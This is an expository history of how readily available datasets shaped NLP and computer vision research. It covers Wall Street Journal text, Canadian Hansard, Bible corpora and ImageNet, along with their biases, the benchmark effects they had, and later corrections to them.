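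In the speech recognition contests that DARPA then sponsored and NIST ran, most of the language modeling was already done for the participants. *CSR-III Text* (Graff, Rosenfeld and Paul, 1995) supplied newswire text and a finished language model to go with the 1994 test recordings. For the 1996 test, the text came from transcripts of news broadcasts, later released in *1996 CSR HUB4 Language Model* (MacIntyre, 1998). A laboratory could start on news with very little preparation, but to work on doctors' notes it had to find the text, record the speakers and persuade other laboratories to compete on the same material.

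Parsing followed a similar course. *Building a large annotated corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) introduced the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences that annotators at the University of Pennsylvania marked with parts of speech and grammatical structure. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini mention nursing notes, computer manuals and telephone conversations among its contents, but news dominated. Of the 4.9 million words with part-of-speech labels by November 1992, Marcus and colleagues attributed 3.1 million to Dow Jones.

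In this case researchers had an alternative, because the project had also annotated the Brown Corpus, a purpose-built dataset of about a million words. ICAME's *Brown Corpus Manual* describes it as 500 samples of prose printed in the United States in 1961, and the samples range from newspaper reports to romantic fiction. By late 1992 the treebank contained slightly more parsed text from Brown than from Dow Jones, so a shortage of parsed text does not explain why researchers settled on the newspaper.

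Researchers probably settled on the *Wall Street Journal* because the Penn Treebank's 1995 release applied a newer and richer style of annotation to a million words of the newspaper and left the Brown Corpus in the old style. Those words came from 2,499 of the 98,732 stories available, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *BLLIP 1987-89 WSJ Corpus Release 1*. By convention, researchers trained their parsers on 20 sections of this text and tested them on section 23, which has about 2,400 sentences. For well over a decade, they judged English parsers by their scores on those sentences.

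The news agency Reuters supplied the standard material for sorting documents by topic. Its Reuters-21578 collection contains 21,578 stories from 1987, with topic labels that Reuters and a software company, Carnegie Group, had assigned while building a commercial system. In 1998 Thorsten Joachims used the collection to show that support vector machines, a rival to neural networks, sorted text better than older methods. The topics were those of a financial news service, and more than half of the 3,299 stories in the usual test set concern company earnings or takeovers. A method could therefore score well overall while doing badly on most of the other topics.

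Finding names in text began as a contest too. In 1995, programs entered in DARPA's sixth Message Understanding Conference had to mark people, organisations and places in *Wall Street Journal* articles. CoNLL-2003, an academic contest, took its English text from 1996 Reuters stories and kept those categories, adding a fourth for all other names. These categories suit a business reader who wants to know which company did what and where. A biologist would have wanted genes and proteins, which required a separate dataset and became a separate line of research.

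### Accuracy outside the news

David McClosky, Eugene Charniak and Mark Johnson measured the loss for parsing in 2006. A widely used parser trained on the *Journal* scored 89.7% on the newspaper's test section and 82.9% on Brown. The score combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it finds. They then recovered much of the loss without using any annotated text from Brown. Adding a second program to choose among the parser's best guesses raised the score to 85.2%, and training the parser on its own analyses of a large amount of further newspaper text raised it to 87.8%. The same system trained on annotated Brown text scored 88.4%, only 0.6 points higher, so the lack of suitable annotation made little difference in the end.

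Language tools performed much worse on text from social media. Alan Ritter and colleagues (2011) ran a standard part-of-speech tagger on tweets and found that it labelled about 80% of the words correctly, compared with 97% on news. Twitter users abbreviate words, misspell them and capitalise inconsistently, whereas newspapers employ editors to prevent this.

In 1997, Richard Lippmann compared speech recognition systems with human listeners. The best systems got about 7% of words wrong when people read business news aloud and 43% wrong in telephone conversations, while listeners' errors rose only from about 1% to 4%. The comparison shows that a good score on newspaper text read aloud was a poor guide to performance on ordinary conversation, though it doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because the telephone systems had been trained on telephone speech.

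Most part-of-speech taggers for English were trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and most of those for German on the *Frankfurter Rundschau*. The newspapers' readers were on average 55 and 47 years old, respectively. In *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age* (2015), Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard tested taggers on customer reviews by people of known age. Controlling for gender and region, they found that the taggers in both languages were more accurate for authors over 45 than for authors under 35. The differences were small compared with the drop in accuracy on tweets, and vocabulary alone did not explain them.

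The authors' age is only one possible explanation. The newspaper articles were more than 20 years old by then, and people who were adults when they appeared may have kept the language habits of that time. If so, a corpus of recent news would shrink the gap, but the gap would remain if the cause is the formality of newspapers. Either way, the usual test could not have revealed the gap, because its text came from the same newspaper.

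### Bullet points as summaries

The websites of CNN and the *Daily Mail* put a few bullet points at the top of each story. In 2015 Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Oxford University, turned these into a reading test. They removed a name from a bullet point and asked a program to fill the gap after reading the story. This gave them over a million questions without having to write any by hand.

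The next year Ramesh Nallapati and colleagues, mostly at IBM, joined each story's bullet points and treated the result as the story's summary. The dataset has about 287,000 training stories, far more than earlier summary collections, and it made neural networks practical for the task. A program called ROUGE scores a system's summary by counting the words and word sequences it shares with the bullet points.

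Reporters put the main facts first, so the opening of a news story serves as a rough summary. Abigail See, Peter Liu and Christopher Manning reported in 2017 that copying the first three sentences of each story scored 40.3 on the basic version of ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Their own neural network, one of the best of its time, scored 39.5. Researchers who wanted high scores had good reason to build systems that stayed close to the opening sentences.

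Only 1.3% of the bullet points repeated a whole sentence from the story, compared with 35% of the sentences See's system wrote, so the bullet points alone don't explain the copying. See and colleagues had built in a way to copy words directly, because earlier networks garbled names and numbers. The copying came from this mechanism combined with ROUGE, which rewarded it, and news stories, which put their main points in the first three sentences. Summarising a meeting or a novel would need a different approach, because neither puts its main points there.

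In 2018, Shashi Narayan, Shay Cohen and Mirella Lapata created XSum, a dataset meant to remove the reward for copying. The BBC begins its stories with a one-sentence summary, so they used that sentence as the right answer and gave systems the rest of the story. Copying the first remaining sentence scored 16.3, against 31.9 for their best network. But the BBC had written the opening sentence for readers who would see it first, so it often contains facts that the rest does not repeat, such as a person's first name. Joshua Maynez and colleagues (2020) found that about 77% of these sentences included something absent from the remaining text. A system had to make up details to match them, so the BBC's layout encouraged invention instead of copying.

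### Parliament and translation

In the mid-1980s Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer looked for other uses for their speech method and chose translation. They imagined that a French speaker had thought of an English sentence E, which then came out as the French sentence F. The machine had to find the E that maximized P(F|E) × P(E). They could estimate P(E) from English text, as in speech recognition, but estimating P(F|E) required a vast number of French sentences with their English translations.

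After Canada's parliament rises each day, translators produce full English and French versions of its debates for the official record, known as Hansard. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) reports that IBM obtained about 100 million English words of this record and the corresponding French. A program matched sentences by length to produce three million pairs, about 99% of which were real translations.

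Accounts differ on whether the problem or the data came first. Jelinek remembered that the group chose French because it was close to English, then went looking for text, and that "luck was with us". According to the Canadian magazine The Walrus, the data came first. Cocke heard about the computer-readable debates from a stranger on an aeroplane. After a tape arrived, the group first used its English half for a spelling checker, but Cocke kept urging his colleagues to look at both languages together. In an early paper, IBM researchers wrote that they chose English and French "because we were able to obtain the bilingual Hansard corpus". That contemporary explanation is better evidence than a recollection from 2009. The idea of statistical translation goes back to 1949, but the group probably chose the languages because it had the tape.

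The program learned word translations without a dictionary. It started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It used these probabilities to estimate which words in each pair of sentences matched, recalculated the probabilities from those estimates, and repeated the process. It learned that "the" usually becomes "le" or "la", and that "not" usually becomes two words, "ne" and "pas".

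The translation model also learned usage specific to the House of Commons. English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!", so the model gave "bravo" a probability of 81% as the translation of "hear". It gave "entendre", the ordinary French verb, only 8%, according to corrected figures in an erratum by Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1991).

The field did not welcome this at first. A reviewer for a 1988 conference rejected IBM's paper, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". By 1993, IBM's system, Candide, could compete with Systran, a leading commercial translator built on hand-written rules. In DARPA's tests, which used a scale from 0 to 1, Candide scored higher than Systran for fluency (0.58 to 0.54) but lower for preserving the meaning (0.67 to 0.74). Candide correctly translated 62 of 100 short sentences from Hansard,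 up from 45 a year earlier.

Not everyone who worked on the Canadian debates turned to statistics. From 1965 to 1981 the government paid for research on translating them by machine. A group in Saskatchewan under Kathleen and Andrew Booth relied on how often parts of speech occur in particular orders, and Kathleen Booth recalled that in 1972 it was the only group with a working program to show. The government cut the group's funds and continued to support one in Montreal that was writing detailed grammars, partly because the official translation service wanted polished French. The Montreal group never managed to translate the debates by machine, though it built a successful program for translating weather bulletins. IBM had better computers, methods from speech recognition and no duty to please translators, and it needed these as much as it needed the tape of the debates.

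Even after the statistical method succeeded, researchers depended on the text they had developed it with. Whitecomb (1992), in *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground*, reported from a conference in Montreal that IBM and Bell Labs were still using the Canadian Hansard after five years because so few other translated texts were available. Lynette Hirschman of MIT said that the cost of obtaining and aligning such texts was holding the approach back. Yorick Wilks, who favoured rules, suspected that French and English made the problem too easy, and wanted to see the method tried on English and German. A decade later, Macklovitch (2003) concluded that the Hansard was the ideal collection of translations, based on criteria such as large volume, free access and regular updates.

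In 2005 Philipp Koehn released Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in 11 languages, which made it possible to test Wilks's suspicion. Koehn trained translation systems for all 110 directions between the languages and scored them with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. Scores ranged from 40.2 for Spanish into French to 10.3 for Dutch into Finnish. BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, and Finnish uses one word where French uses several, which lowers its score. Even so, the range supports Wilks, since the speeches and the method were the same throughout.

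WMT, a series of open contests for translation systems, began in 2005 and scored its first entries on Europarl, according to Koehn (2025) in *20 Years of WMT*. The organisers later switched the test to news, which more people want translated. Newspapers seldom publish their articles in two languages, so researchers lacked training data that matched the test. In *20 Years of Statistical Machine Translation*, Koehn (2009) asked whether this was fair, since systems trained mainly on politicians' speeches had to translate news such as football reports.

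### Scripture for languages with little else

Most languages have no bilingual parliament and many have no newspaper, but they often have a Bible. According to Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, the Bible is appealing because translators have carefully rendered it into more than 2,000 languages and its numbered verses make the versions easy to align. Searches of the field's main archive of papers returned at least 1,920 results for "bible" and at least 291 for "quran". Hutchinson read 88 of the papers that mention the Bible and classed 48% as dealing with at least one Indigenous language. When papers explain what the Bible is, they mostly describe its size, availability and many languages, and seldom mention that it is a religious text.

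The supply of language data depends on missionaries. SIL International, an American organisation that translates the Bible, has also provided linguists with much of their software and other infrastructure. Its priorities differ from those of people who want to save languages, and the most endangered languages are the least likely to receive its attention. A language can therefore have data because someone hoped to convert its speakers, even when languages in greater need have none.

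Scripture also limits what a translation system can learn, because it repeats words like "arise!" but contains few of the words people need at a clinic or a bank. Agić and Vulić (2019) introduced JW300, a more modern collection from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, with about 100,000 sentences in each of some 300 languages. Most of it comes from the magazines *Awake!* and *Watchtower*, which discuss health, family and work as well as doctrine. Masakhane, a volunteer network that builds language tools for African languages, trained translation systems on it. In 2023 the network received legal advice that this infringed copyright. It asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused.

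In the same year Vineel Pratap and colleagues at Meta used recordings of the New Testament to train speech recognition for more than 1,100 languages. Meta reported that religious training did not make the system produce noticeably more religious language, whereas the office letters had favoured "code". Meta's method predicts letters directly from the sound and relies less on which words usually follow one another. The harm a narrow corpus does therefore depends partly on the method.

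### What shared news made possible, and what language models have changed

There is a strong defence of the field's reliance on newspaper text. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) recalls how bad the field's reputation had become. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce of Bell Labs persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce wrote that speech recognition work had been "an experience, not an experiment", because researchers built elaborate systems that failed and taught them nothing certain. Sharing the same text and a fixed scoring rule met this objection. Newcomers could enter without collecting data, everyone could see which changes had helped, and funders could watch the errors fall each year. Liberman credits the approach with many small improvements that together made speech recognition and translation useful, without any major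 breakthrough.

Some of the improvements also carried over to other kinds of text. McClosky's second program, developed on the *Journal*, cut errors on Brown as well. But the defence shows only that researchers needed a common text. Brown could have filled that role for parsing, though programs would have lost some of the advantage of practising on one uniform style. It was unsuitable for dictation because a million words are far too few for counting word triples. No obvious alternative for dictation matched the newspaper in size and price, so it would be unfair to call its use there a mistake.

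In 2001 Moore, a speech researcher, doubted that more data would be enough even for speech recognition. In *There's No Data Like More Data*, he plotted one system's errors against its hours of training speech and extended the line. He projected that after ten thousand hours, roughly what a ten-year-old has heard, the system would still get 12% of words wrong, and that near-perfect recognition might take 10 million hours. He called for models that learn more from each hour. In 2022 OpenAI trained its Whisper system on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and it got fewer than 3% of words wrong on recorded audiobooks, which are easier to recognize than the broadcasts in Moore's graph. Developers had changed the models as he asked, but they had also collected far more data.

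For English and other widely written languages, pretraining on the web has largely ended the dependence on news. A language model is trained on tweets, recipes and court rulings before it is used to find names, and it can do that task with few annotated examples or none. Shuheng Liu and Alan Ritter (2023) trained more than 20 systems on the 1996 Reuters stories and tested them on news from 2020. Several older systems had become less accurate, but those built on large pretrained models showed no sign of decline.

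In 2022 Tanya Goyal, Junyi Jessy Li and Greg Durrett compared summaries from GPT-3, an OpenAI model given a plain instruction, with summaries from systems trained on the CNN and BBC datasets. People strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but ROUGE, for years the standard score, rated them lower. ROUGE had therefore measured resemblance to a website's bullet points better than it measured what readers wanted.

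Smaller languages have gained much less from the web, because much of the web text in them is the same scripture. Hutchinson reports that Sneha Kudugunta and colleagues (2023) checked an early version of MADLAD-400, a collection of web text that then covered 498 languages, and found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them. They found significant amounts of material from the Jehovah's Witnesses in another 37.

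## How did ImageNet change what computer vision worked on?

Language researchers had millions of words from newspapers and parliaments, but computer vision had no comparable archive until photo sharing spread on the web. Researchers who wanted a program to recognise everyday objects typically had a few thousand pictures in a few dozen categories. In the early 2000s Fei-Fei Li worked on methods that learn to recognise an object from a few examples, because pictures were scarce online and digital cameras were expensive. Around 2007, as a junior professor at Princeton, she began collecting millions of pictures for what became ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition for about a decade.

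### A picture for every noun

The plan for ImageNet came from WordNet, a dictionary that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups English words with the same meaning into entries and arranges the entries in a tree, so that "husky" sits below "working dog", "dog" and "mammal". Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet, told Li about an abandoned project to find one picture for each entry, and Li decided to find hundreds for each. According to *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), a critical history of ImageNet by Emily Denton and colleagues, senior faculty warned Li that this was too ambitious for a junior professor, and reviewers rejected her applications for federal funding.

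To build *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) sought 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun entries. For each entry, they sent the English synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so they varied the queries. For "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they repeated searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This yielded more than 10,000 candidates per entry on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

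People had to pick those out. In a talk on the project's history, Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, recalled the sum that ruled out hiring students. With 40,000 entries, 10,000 candidates for each, three people checking every picture and a speed of two pictures a second, the work would take

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds,

or about 19 years without a break. The team also considered letting a program help with the sorting. But then the labels would be only as good as the programs of the day, which the dataset was supposed to improve.

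The team finally used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers in 167 countries compared candidate pictures with a definition and marked those that matched. Some categories needed more votes than others, so at least ten workers first voted on a sample from each category to show how reliable their votes were. A picture with two votes in favour and none against was 97% likely to show a cat but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat, so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. When other people rechecked pictures from 80 categories, they judged 99.7% correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reported that the collection had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

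### Deliberate plan, convenient pictures

ImageNet was arguably not a convenience dataset. Its makers started from a list of what they wanted to cover, spent years collecting images for it, and discarded most of what search engines returned. They wanted to shift the field's attention from models to data, and no existing collection was large enough.

Yet ImageNet's creators took nearly all their material from what was already available. The categories came from WordNet, which Miller had built to describe how words relate to each other, so it includes nouns that are hard to show in a photograph, such as "two-year-old horse". The pictures came from what people had chosen to put online and search engines could find. As Denton and colleagues point out, this is why trout in ImageNet tend to appear as fishing trophies and lobsters as dinner. Workers could reject pictures that didn't show a lobster,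 but they couldn't add pictures the searches had missed, such as one of a lobster on the sea floor.

ImageNet's category list and checking process were purpose-built, but its photographs were chosen for convenience. For many later users, all of ImageNet was a convenience dataset. A hospital team that trained a network on ImageNet before training it on X-rays did not need ImageNet's categories, but used the dataset because it was large, free and already labelled.

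### A thousand categories, 120 of them dogs

From 2010 to 2017, the ImageNet team ran a yearly contest on a 1,000-category subset of the dataset, with about 1.2 million training images. The team modeled it on PASCAL VOC, a contest that had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. When researchers say "ImageNet", they usually mean the 2012 version of this subset.

The organisers picked the first thousand categories at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. No category could contain another, so "dog" could not appear beside "husky". In 2011 they added the task of drawing a box around the object and changed 321 categories, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that are hard to box. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog, to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. This made 120 breeds by their count, or 118 by the count in *Datasets*. The contest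 kept this list afterwards.

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge chose dogs deliberately, but dogs were also an easy choice because ImageNet already had so many pictures of them. In 2009 it had 147 dog categories, more than any other image collection its makers knew of, because WordNet lists breeds separately and owners presumably photograph their dogs often. Only three of the challenge's 1,000 categories are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

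Every ImageNet category had 100 test pictures, so a subject with more categories counted for more of the score. Dogs made up 12% of the score and people 0.3%, which gave teams far more to gain from work on recognizing dogs than people.

Another shortcut was to give each picture only one label, even if it showed several objects. The contest therefore let a program give five answers and counted it as right if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five answers are wrong. The organisers also tried counting only the first answer, and penalising a confusion of two breeds less than a confusion of a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error.

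### AlexNet

The winners of the first two contests relied on hand-designed features. Their programs described small patches of a picture, for example by the directions of their edges, and support vector machines sorted the descriptions into categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that learned its features from the raw pixels. The network, now known as AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

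*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million weights and five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the whole picture, so a network that has learned a pattern in one place can recognize it anywhere. The team trained the network on graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any one part.

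The table gives the winners' top-5 error rates in per cent. The figures up to 2013 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | designed features | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox | designed features | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | neural network | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | neural networks | 11.7 |
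| 2014 | GoogLeNet | neural network | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | neural network | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | neural network | 2.25 |

The great majority of entrants used convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. Some accounts call the 2015 result superhuman because its error rate was lower than the 5.1% of a person who had practised on the categories. The choice of categories helped the networks do better than that person. Li and Deng list telling similar categories apart among the person's main difficulties, and few people can name the 120 breeds of dog that the categories included.

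Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, and neural networks had already improved speech recognition before 2012, so *Academic competitions* (2023) treats the contest as a catalyst and test bed for the new methods rather than their source. But the contest did affect which methods spread. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers adopted dropout and batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale, because they raised ImageNet scores. ImageNet's size also mattered, because a network with 60 million weights would probably have memorised the few thousand pictures in earlier datasets without learning much that applied to new pictures.

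### From contest to training ground

Soon after 2012, researchers found that a network trained on ImageNet was useful for other tasks. They replaced its last layer, which chooses among the 1,000 categories, with a new one for their own task and continued training on their own pictures. The earlier layers already responded to edges, surfaces and parts of objects, so a few thousand new examples could be enough. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) suspect that the deep learning revolution would not have happened if ImageNet had remained an isolated task.

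Object detection, which means finding and naming every object in a picture, changed first. The detection dataset PASCAL VOC had too few labelled pictures to train a large network from scratch. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet, retrained it on PASCAL, and beat the best earlier detection score by more than 30%. Systems for many other tasks also have an image-classification network at their core, as *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) notes, so improvements made for the ImageNet contest reached them too.

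Medical images look very different from ImageNet's, but medical researchers adopted the same method. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford took a network pretrained on ImageNet, retrained it on about 129,000 pictures of skin diseases, and found that it identified skin cancers about as well as 21 dermatologists. Two years later Maithra Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining made little difference on large sets of eye photographs and chest X-rays, and that much smaller networks did about as well as the standard ImageNet designs. Medical researchers had apparently adopted larger networks than these tasks needed.

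In 2019 Girshick, Kaiming He and Piotr Dollár found something similar for detection. Networks that started from random weights caught up with pretrained ones if they trained longer on COCO, a detection dataset of more than 100,000 pictures. Pretraining saved time and still helped a great deal when only about 1,000 pictures were available.

ImageNet's particular categories may have mattered less than the number and variety of its photographs. In 2016, Minyoung Huh, Pulkit Agrawal and Alexei Efros merged the 1,000 categories into 127 broader ones, and networks trained on the broader categories transferred to other tasks almost as well. So the dog breeds that counted for so much in the contest probably did little to shape what other systems learned from ImageNet.

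In 2019, Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le found that higher ImageNet scores usually meant better results on 12 other datasets, though ImageNet pretraining helped little with distinguishing models of cars or aircraft. Like ImageNet, most of those datasets consisted of photographs from the web. In 2023, Alex Fang, Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt tested six practical tasks, such as identifying animals photographed by automatic wildlife cameras, and found that a higher ImageNet score often brought no improvement.

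Other fields also copied the dataset's form. Denton and colleagues describe how building an "ImageNet of x" became a standard way to do research. Examples include ShapeNet, a dataset of three-dimensional models of objects, and MusicNet, which has 330 classical music recordings and over a million labels for the timing of notes.

### Name that dataset

A year before AlexNet, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) tested whether picture datasets represented the visual world. Torralba and Efros took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets, including ImageNet, and trained a program to identify which dataset a new picture came from. The program was right 39% of the time. If every dataset were a fair sample of the same world, it could only have guessed, and would have been right 8% of the time.

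The program could identify the source dataset partly because the collections covered different subjects. Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from images in five datasets. The program still named the correct source 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had more racing cars.

They then trained car recognisers on one dataset and tested them on others, scoring each out of 100 on how well it ranked pictures with cars above pictures without. A recogniser trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 on ImageNet and 34.4 on average on five other datasets. Such drops reflect both the change of dataset and the difficulty of the test sets, some of which are easier than others. The ImageNet recogniser for people, for instance, did better on the other datasets than on ImageNet. Comparing recognisers on the same test set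 avoids this problem. On ImageNet's cars, recognisers trained on the other five datasets averaged 29.4, about half the score of the one trained on ImageNet.

Datasets then grew much larger, and Liu and He repeated the identification test on three of the largest. One came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the other two from the wider web. After training on a million pictures from each, a modern network named the right source for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers, who could browse the training pictures as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He divided a single dataset at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It did no better than guessing on new pictures, so the success on the original three datasets came from real differences between them.

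The differences may have little to do with what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that typical picture sizes differ between the datasets. Training requires shrinking all the pictures to one size, which leaves fine traces that depend on the original size. Networks could identify datasets from such traces even in computer-generated patterns that showed no objects. Liu and He had blurred the pictures and added noise to exclude technical clues, but traces of resizing can survive this. When Saleknia and Sabokrou used a program to group the pictures by content, without source labels, the groups matched the sources hardly better than chance.

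That last test is weak, however. If every collection contains dogs and beaches, the program will put dogs in one group and beaches in another, even if one collection has twice as many beaches. Liu and He's volunteers beat chance, and they mentioned people and scenery in the Flickr pictures and products on white backgrounds in one of the web sets. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) also found differences in content by reducing pictures to one kind of information at a time, such as the objects in them. So the collections do differ in what they show, but probably by much less than 84.7% suggests.

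### A second test set

By 2019 thousands of researchers had been tuning their programs against the same ImageNet test pictures for years, so some of the apparent progress might not have been real. To check, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, from 10,000 new Flickr pictures in the same categories. They had Mechanical Turk workers check the pictures and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs' first answers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set.

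The programs ranked in nearly the same order on the new test as on the old one, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one on the new. If researchers had merely been fitting their programs to the old pictures, the newest programs should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

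In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues explained most of the drop in accuracy. Recht's team had tried to make the new pictures as difficult as the old ones by comparing how many workers agreed that a picture fitted its category. Each picture got only a few votes, so some doubtful ones were accepted by chance. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

The retest is strong evidence that the contest measured real progress on pictures like its own. It can't show broader progress, because the new pictures came from the same website and had the same 1,000 labels.

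### Texture and shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks trained on ImageNet recognized objects by shape or by texture. They showed people and networks pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it only 22% of the time.

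To find out whether the network's design or its training data was responsible, the researchers repainted ImageNet's training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the category. The same type of network, trained on these pictures, classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It could already learn shapes, but texture was easier to use in ordinary photographs. Because the researchers changed only the pictures, this is some of the clearest evidence that a dataset influenced what a method learned.

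The training procedure also affects the preference for texture. Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Kornblith showed in 2020 that the usual practice of training on random crops strengthened it, while distorting colours and blurring the pictures weakened it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that testing a network on pictures with conflicting clues shows which clue it favours, but not which one it needs. They removed shape, texture or colour from pictures separately and measured how much performance fell. The networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning small outlines such as that of an ear, though newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence considerably. This result and the earlier finding of a texture bias are both consistent with a network that makes little use of an object's overall outline, so the newer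 study mostly corrects how the problem was described rather than showing that it doesn't exist.

### Whose grooms, whose kitchens

ImageNet's photographs came from the web, so they mainly showed places where people were uploading photographs. In 2017 Shreya Shankar and colleagues at Google estimated where the pictures came from. Of those they could locate, 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. They also took programs trained on similar pictures and tested them on photographs of bridegrooms from several countries. The programs recognised grooms from the United States and Australia more confidently than grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

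Household objects also vary between homes. Soap, for example, is often a plain bar in poorer homes and a pump bottle in richer ones. In 2019, Terrance DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested commercial recognition systems on photographs of household items from around the world. The systems were 15 to 20 points more accurate on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. The companies' training data were private, so the researchers could not trace the gap to ImageNet.

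Megan Richards and colleagues at Meta examined nearly 100 vision models in 2023 and found that the gap between regions widened as models improved, more than tripling from the weakest models to the best. Retraining only the last layer on more representative pictures cut the gap by over two-thirds. The networks could evidently pick out the relevant features but had seen too few examples of what objects look like in other places.

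### People as categories

WordNet includes insults among its nouns, so the full ImageNet had categories for them. Workers sorted photographs of real people under labels such as "bad person", "drug addict" and "call girl". Majority voting works for labels like "husky" because a dog's breed is a matter of fact, but nobody can tell from a photograph that someone is a bad person. Denton and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that everyone sees the same thing in a picture, which also made the workers interchangeable. They add that ImageNet's makers never disclosed what the workers were paid.

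In September 2019 Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen released *ImageNet Roulette*, an app that applied these labels to photographs of people's faces. Five days later the ImageNet team removed about half of its pictures of people. The team had examined 2,832 categories of person, judged 1,593 of them offensive or sensitive, and found that only 158 of the rest described something visible in a picture. In 2021 the team blurred the faces in the contest pictures, which lowered recognition accuracy by at most one percentage point.

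The offensive labels probably affected fewer systems than the publicity suggested, because most researchers used the contest subset, which had only three categories of people. Some, however, pretrained models on the full collection, and Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* reports that harmful categories remain in versions that developers still use. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) argues that even inoffensive labels treat a person's identity as one of a fixed number of types that a program can read from appearance, an objection that filtering out labels cannot answer.

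### After the contest

The organisers ended the contest in 2017 and handed the remaining tasks to Kaggle, a website for data competitions. By then Google was training on an internal collection of 300 million pictures. In 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, which learned from 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text. It matched ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labelled pictures. Developers of general vision models have since relied mainly on image–text collections such as LAION, so a list of 1,000 nouns no longer limits what a model can name. Tests have also moved from naming objects to answering questions that require reasoning, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes.

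Accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories is still the most commonly reported result in visual recognition, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They relabelled the 50,000 pictures that researchers normally use for this test and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the pictures needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories.

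This seems to contradict the 99.7% that ImageNet's makers had measured. The likely explanation is that their checkers only had to say whether a proposed label fitted the picture. Few laypeople would object to the label "Saharan horned viper" on a picture of a sandy-coloured snake. Volkov and colleagues traced one such picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder, an American species. Their own annotators weren't wildlife experts either, and the team expects some errors to remain.

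ImageNetV2 has similar faults because it copied the original categories and procedure. With the new labels, accuracy rises by up to 1.2 points for networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way, but by 5 to 6 points for language models that also accept images as input. The old labels made the language models look worse at recognising objects than they were.

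## What did web crawls make easy to learn?

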